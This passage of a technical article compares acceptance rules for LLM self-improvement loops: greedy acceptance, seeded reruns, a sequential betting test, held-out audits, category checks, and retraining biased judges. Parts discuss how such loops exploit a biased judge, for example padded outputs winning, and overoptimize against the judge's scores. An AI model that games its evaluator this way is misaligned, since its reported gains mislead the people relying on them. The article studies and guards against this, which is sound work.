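where *h*² is the real share from the one-round model. The loop should accept the candidate only if this estimate is positive. If the candidates' errors are independent, Hu and Tang show that this happens when the measured gain exceeds

τ = −μ · *e*² / *s*²

In the pilot runs with the smallest model on Banking77, later rewrites had μ = −4.6 and *s* = 5.1 points. With 16 test items and the error variance used earlier, *e* is 7.9 points, so the threshold is 4.6 · 62.5 / 26, or about 11 points. A candidate must therefore answer at least two more questions correctly than the incumbent. A candidate that answers only one more correctly scores 6.25 points higher, but the best estimate is that it is 1.4 points worse. With 256 items, the threshold falls to 0.7 points, which still requires at least two more correct answers (own calculation).

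Greedy acceptance, another name for the keep-if-better rule, is right only if the average proposal is neutral. The more alike the candidates are, the higher the threshold. If the average proposal is good, the threshold is negative, and the formula accepts some candidates that score below the incumbent. An early version of Hu and Tang's rule, which estimated μ and *s* during the run, accepted several such candidates because its estimate of μ was outdated. That run peaked at 18.4 points above its start and ended 5.8 points above it. Hu and Tang then added the requirement that the measured gain be positive.

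On single decisions with 16 fresh questions, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average. A rule based on this estimate, with μ and *s* from pilot runs, did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted changes 8% of the time instead of 44%. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful. With 128 questions, its advantage shrank to 0.08 points. When the pilot runs came from a different task, the rule was no better than an ordinary significance test.

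### A second run for small gains

If a score depends on a random seed, the loop can rerun a promising candidate. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), a team of research agents all work from one current best version, so a single lucky acceptance distorts every later comparison. The system immediately accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations of the noise. A smaller gain needs a second run with a new seed, and both runs must beat the current version. The system estimates the noise from these pairs of runs, so it needs no separate experiments to measure it.

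If the incumbent's score is exact, this rule lowers the chance of accepting a worthless change from 50% to 26%, and of accepting a change that is one standard deviation worse from 16% to 2.6%. It also lowers the chance of accepting a change that is one standard deviation better, from 84% to 73% (own calculation).

On the nanochat training task, the noise in the validation loss had a standard deviation of about 0.0007. Starting from a script they had already improved, the agents accepted seven more changes in 100 experiments and lowered the loss by 0.0047. The average gain per change was about one standard deviation (own calculation), so a single run could not have distinguished most of these changes from luck, although the total gain is well above the noise. Gao, Fang and Zitnik tested the system without several of its parts, but they did not report removing this rule alone, so its contribution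 is unknown.

### A test that bets on the candidate

Repeating every comparison a fixed number of times wastes effort on obvious cases and provides too little evidence for close ones. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) instead uses a test that collects evidence until it is decisive. The test gives the incumbent and the candidate the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. Each remaining question counts as a win or a loss for the candidate.

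The test starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on a win each time. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. Suppose the candidate wins twice, loses once and then wins eight times. The wealth rises to 2.25, falls to 1.13, and then climbs to 19.2 after seven more wins and 28.8 after the eighth. The loop accepts the candidate at that point because the wealth has passed 20. Without the loss, eight wins in total would have been enough.

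The limit of 20 corresponds to a 5% risk. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a win is at most as likely as a loss, so the bets make no money on average. The wealth therefore averages at most 1, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs.

Because the bet is fixed, the test often misses small gains. If the candidate wins fewer than 63% of the questions on which the two versions differ, the bet tends to lose more than it gains. Suppose the versions differ on a fifth of all questions and the candidate wins 60% of those, a real gain of 4 points. The test will accept the candidate less than half the time, even with unlimited questions (own calculation).

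ZayxShawn tried the betting test on small Qwen agents, with another language model suggesting changes to their prompts. The loop reused the same 40 questions to decide which changes to accept, and its decisions were checked on 120 separate questions. In one experiment, the agents sampled their answers at random, so their scores fluctuated, and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement on the check questions. The weakest agent lost 4.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.0 over three runs, while the strongest lost none. With the betting test, the agents made less than one change per run and stayed at their starting accuracy, but an ordinary paired test did equally well.

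In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so removing it was a real improvement. The betting test accepted only that change. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them were useless or harmful. For the middle-sized agent, both rules gained 57 points. For the largest, the betting test gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy result varied so much over five runs that the difference may be due to chance. With a milder planted instruction, the betting test gained 14 points and greedy acceptance 18.

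### One decision or a whole run

The 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately, not to the whole run. Over 700 rounds of useless candidates, it would allow up to 35 false acceptances on average, more than the 20 changes that Karpathy's two-day run kept. Holding the whole run to 5% by giving each candidate an equal share of the risk would raise the required wealth from 20 to 14,000, which a candidate could reach with 24 wins in a row (own calculation).

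*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a rule that gives each new candidate a smaller share of a fixed error budget. The rule may reject every candidate indefinitely, and there is no proof that the paper's combination of methods is safe when the agent can exploit the remaining errors. ZayxShawn also tried a correction for multiple tests, which sometimes missed the planted improvement.

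*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves a guarantee for whole runs with a simpler rule. The loop draws fresh items in every round and accepts a candidate only if its measured gain exceeds a margin larger than the likely error. With high probability, every accepted change is then a real improvement. But with a 3-point margin and a 5% risk over a whole run of 700 rounds, the formula requires about 23,000 fresh items per round (own calculation).

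### Why stricter rules did not improve whole runs

In Hu and Tang's planned runs, none of the alternative acceptance rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. With 16 reused items, the rule based on pilot runs finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average (standard error 1.1). A rule that picked the winner on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). A rule that used a significance test at the 5% level finished 7.4 and 12.3 points below greedy acceptance on TREC for the two models.

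These results seem to conflict with ZayxShawn's because the loops had different room for improvement. Where no real gain was available, a rule that rejected every change missed nothing. In Hu and Tang's loops, large improvements were still possible on TREC. The smaller model's eight greedy runs accepted 22 changes and gained 13.7 points on average, while the runs with the significance test accepted two changes and gained 6.3. On Banking77, where good proposals were rare, the runs with the test accepted no changes and stayed at the starting accuracy, while the greedy runs ended 0.6 points lower.

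The two experiments also scored candidates differently. Hu and Tang's software stored every answer, so lock-in probably made greedy acceptance fairly strict already, with about two accepted changes per run. ZayxShawn's experiment sampled answers, which gave useless candidates many new chances to look better. This difference is probably much of the explanation, though neither experiment isolated it.

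Hu and Tang tested PACE's published rule on single decisions but not over whole runs. With 16 items, it accepted almost no changes because it requires at least eight more wins than losses. They also tested a related betting rule in exploratory runs, and it accepted no changes with 16 items.

A strict acceptance rule is most useful when scores fluctuate and good proposals are rare. When large gains are still available, it can do more harm than good.

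### Persistent error: data the loop has not used

No acceptance rule can detect luck that recurs when the same test items are reused. An audit can detect it by scoring the first and current versions on items the loop has never used. Hu and Tang calculated how much the gain measured by such an audit would have differed from the real gain in 151 runs with 16 selection items.

| Items in the audit | Extra evaluations | Typical error of the reported gain |
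|---|---|---|
| None (the loop's own scores) | 0 | 15.5 points |
| 16 | 32 | 10.7 |
| 32 | 64 | 7.7 |
| 64 | 128 | 5.7 |
| 128 | 256 | 4.4 |

The 64-item audit requires a tenth as much judging as the loop itself and removes the average overstatement of 10.8 points. But its error of 5.7 points is almost as large as the average real gain in these runs, 6.2 points. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items. If a gain must be twice its standard error, 4 points requires about 425 items and 2 points about 1,700 (own calculation from the published errors).

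An audit corrects the reported progress but doesn't change the work itself. If the owner starts using audit scores to choose between versions, the audit items become another selection set. Hamm and Zhang propose using a hidden set to decide which candidates to accept, revealing only whether each one was accepted, and replacing the set after a fixed number of acceptances.

When a gain may come from a lucky random seed, the audit needs new seeds. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, had an agent tune the training of spacecraft controllers. After the search, they reran the best settings on fresh seeds and credited a gain only if the new average beat the baseline by at least two noise standard deviations. They then undid the agent's edits one at a time to see which mattered. In a rendezvous task, the gain was about 15 standard deviations. Five edits mattered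 individually and four seemed to do nothing, but undoing those four together made the controller worse, so Jain and Linares kept all nine. A similar check on the 20 changes from Karpathy's run would show how many contributed to the 11%.

### Comparing with the starting version

An average can also rise while one kind of task gets worse, so many loops check each category against the incumbent and allow a small drop. Hamm and Zhang prove that these drops can add up. If a loop allows a 2-point drop per change, a category could lose 40 points over 20 accepted changes, even if every measurement is exact (own calculation). Checking each category against the starting version instead limits the loss over the whole run to 2 points, plus measurement error. This fixed reference helps for the same reason that fixed scores and repeated matches against earlier versions limit the damage from close calls.

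Hamm and Zhang then ran prompt-editing loops with a language model. Without any category check, the loop lost a category at some point in 13 of 30 runs while the average rose. With a check against the starting version or the best level reached so far, this happened in none of 30. The losses were never visible in the final prompt, so a test at the end would have missed them, but they matter if people use the system while it is changing. A stricter check also rejects changes that would have raised the average.

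### Systematic bias: labels from outside

Even a strict test can easily accept a change that wins because the judge is biased. Suppose a judge compares the texts that two prompts produce and prefers the padded one 90% of the time. The betting test would accept the padding after about 10 comparisons, or about 23 if the allowed risk were reduced from 5% to 0.1% (own calculation). More votes and held-out items don't help if the same judge supplies the verdicts, so correcting the bias requires information from another source.

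Reddy M and Karmakar tested one such correction on their small program-search task. In each of ten rounds, a learned judge picked the 32 programs it rated highest out of 512. The researchers ran those 32, added the results to the judge's training data and retrained the judge. The true value of the judge's top choice rose from 0.154 to 0.306. With a judge that never changed, that value fell from 0.154 to 0.125.

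The advantage held after 12 rounds in a larger search space, where the results were 0.312 against 0.180 with a weak judge and 0.358 against 0.272 with a stronger one. But retraining closed only part of the gap to an error-free judge that runs every program. In the original hill climb, retraining raised the result from 0.178 to 0.297, while the error-free judge reached 0.869.

Storing scores protects a loop only while the judge stays the same. In the larger hill climb, the search kept the incumbent's old score after each retraining of the judge, so it compared new candidates with a score from an earlier version of the judge. The search stalled and did no better than with the frozen judge. Rescoring the incumbent after every retraining raised the result from 0.207 to 0.282.

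The choice of which versions to label also matters. In the first experiment, 150 labels on programs the judge had selected improved it more than 1,500 labels on random programs did, because the selected programs revealed the errors that the search was exploiting. This advantage disappeared when one judge had to cover many real Python problems, and Reddy M and Karmakar could not explain why.

Correcting the judge's scores changes which version the loop chooses only if it changes the order of the scores. Showing a language-model judge a list of its past mistakes made its scores less accurate. A small model trained on the judge's scores and on features of the code reduced the average scoring error on selected programs from 0.352 to 0.146. This did not lead to better programs in that test, but the original judge's first choice was already perfect on 34 of the 40 problems.

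The source of the labels made a large difference in the reinforcement-learning experiment. In two further runs, each using a different source, Reddy M and Karmakar retrained the learned judge every 25 steps on new labels for 10% of the recent programs.

| Source of new labels | True score after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| None (frozen judge) | 0.063 |
| A language model's estimates | 0.288 |
| Running the programs | 0.397 |
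| No learned judge, tests score every program | 0.460 |

The language model's labels were off by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they prevented much of the collapse. Outside labels for prose and research plans cost more because people or a much better judge have to supply them.

### Limiting the total amount of selection

An owner who cannot correct the judge can still stop selecting before its bias does much damage. On the best-of-*n* curve that fitted the first overoptimization experiments, stopping at half the KL divergence of the peak keeps 91% of the largest possible gain, and going to twice the peak's divergence keeps 83% (own calculation). These shares are the same for any values of the curve's two constants, so on this curve stopping early loses less of the gain than stopping late by the same factor. However, the owner cannot locate the peak from the judge's own score.

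How much a loop loses by stopping early depends on how quickly its improvements run out. Hu and Tang's loops with the newer Qwen3.5-4B could have stopped after the first round and lost almost nothing. For the older models on TREC, stopping after the first round would have kept only 38% to 54% of the final gain.

Jain and Linares use a more flexible limit, ending their search when six successful runs in a row fail to beat the earlier best by more than the measured noise. This would stop a loop that has run out of improvements, but not one whose scores are still rising because of padding. A cap on length stops the padding directly, but it also blocks any improvement that needs more words.

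The table matches the errors with their usual signs and remedies.

| Kind of error | Symptom in the logs | What helps | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | The same version gets different scores, and accepted gains shrink when the loop scores them again | More items, a second seed, a threshold suited to the proposals | Adding up the gains in the log |
| Persistent error from reused items or seeds | The loop's score rises while the held-out score stays flat | An audit on untouched items or new seeds | Repeating the same test |
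| Persistent error from faulty scoring | A sudden or perfect score that nothing can beat, or no symptom at all | A different measurement, and a check of what actually ran | More items scored by the same software |
| Systematic bias | One feature, such as length, keeps growing, and the same judge's held-out scores rise too | Outside labels on the versions the judge prefers, a cap on the feature, an earlier stop | More votes, stricter thresholds, more items for the same judge |
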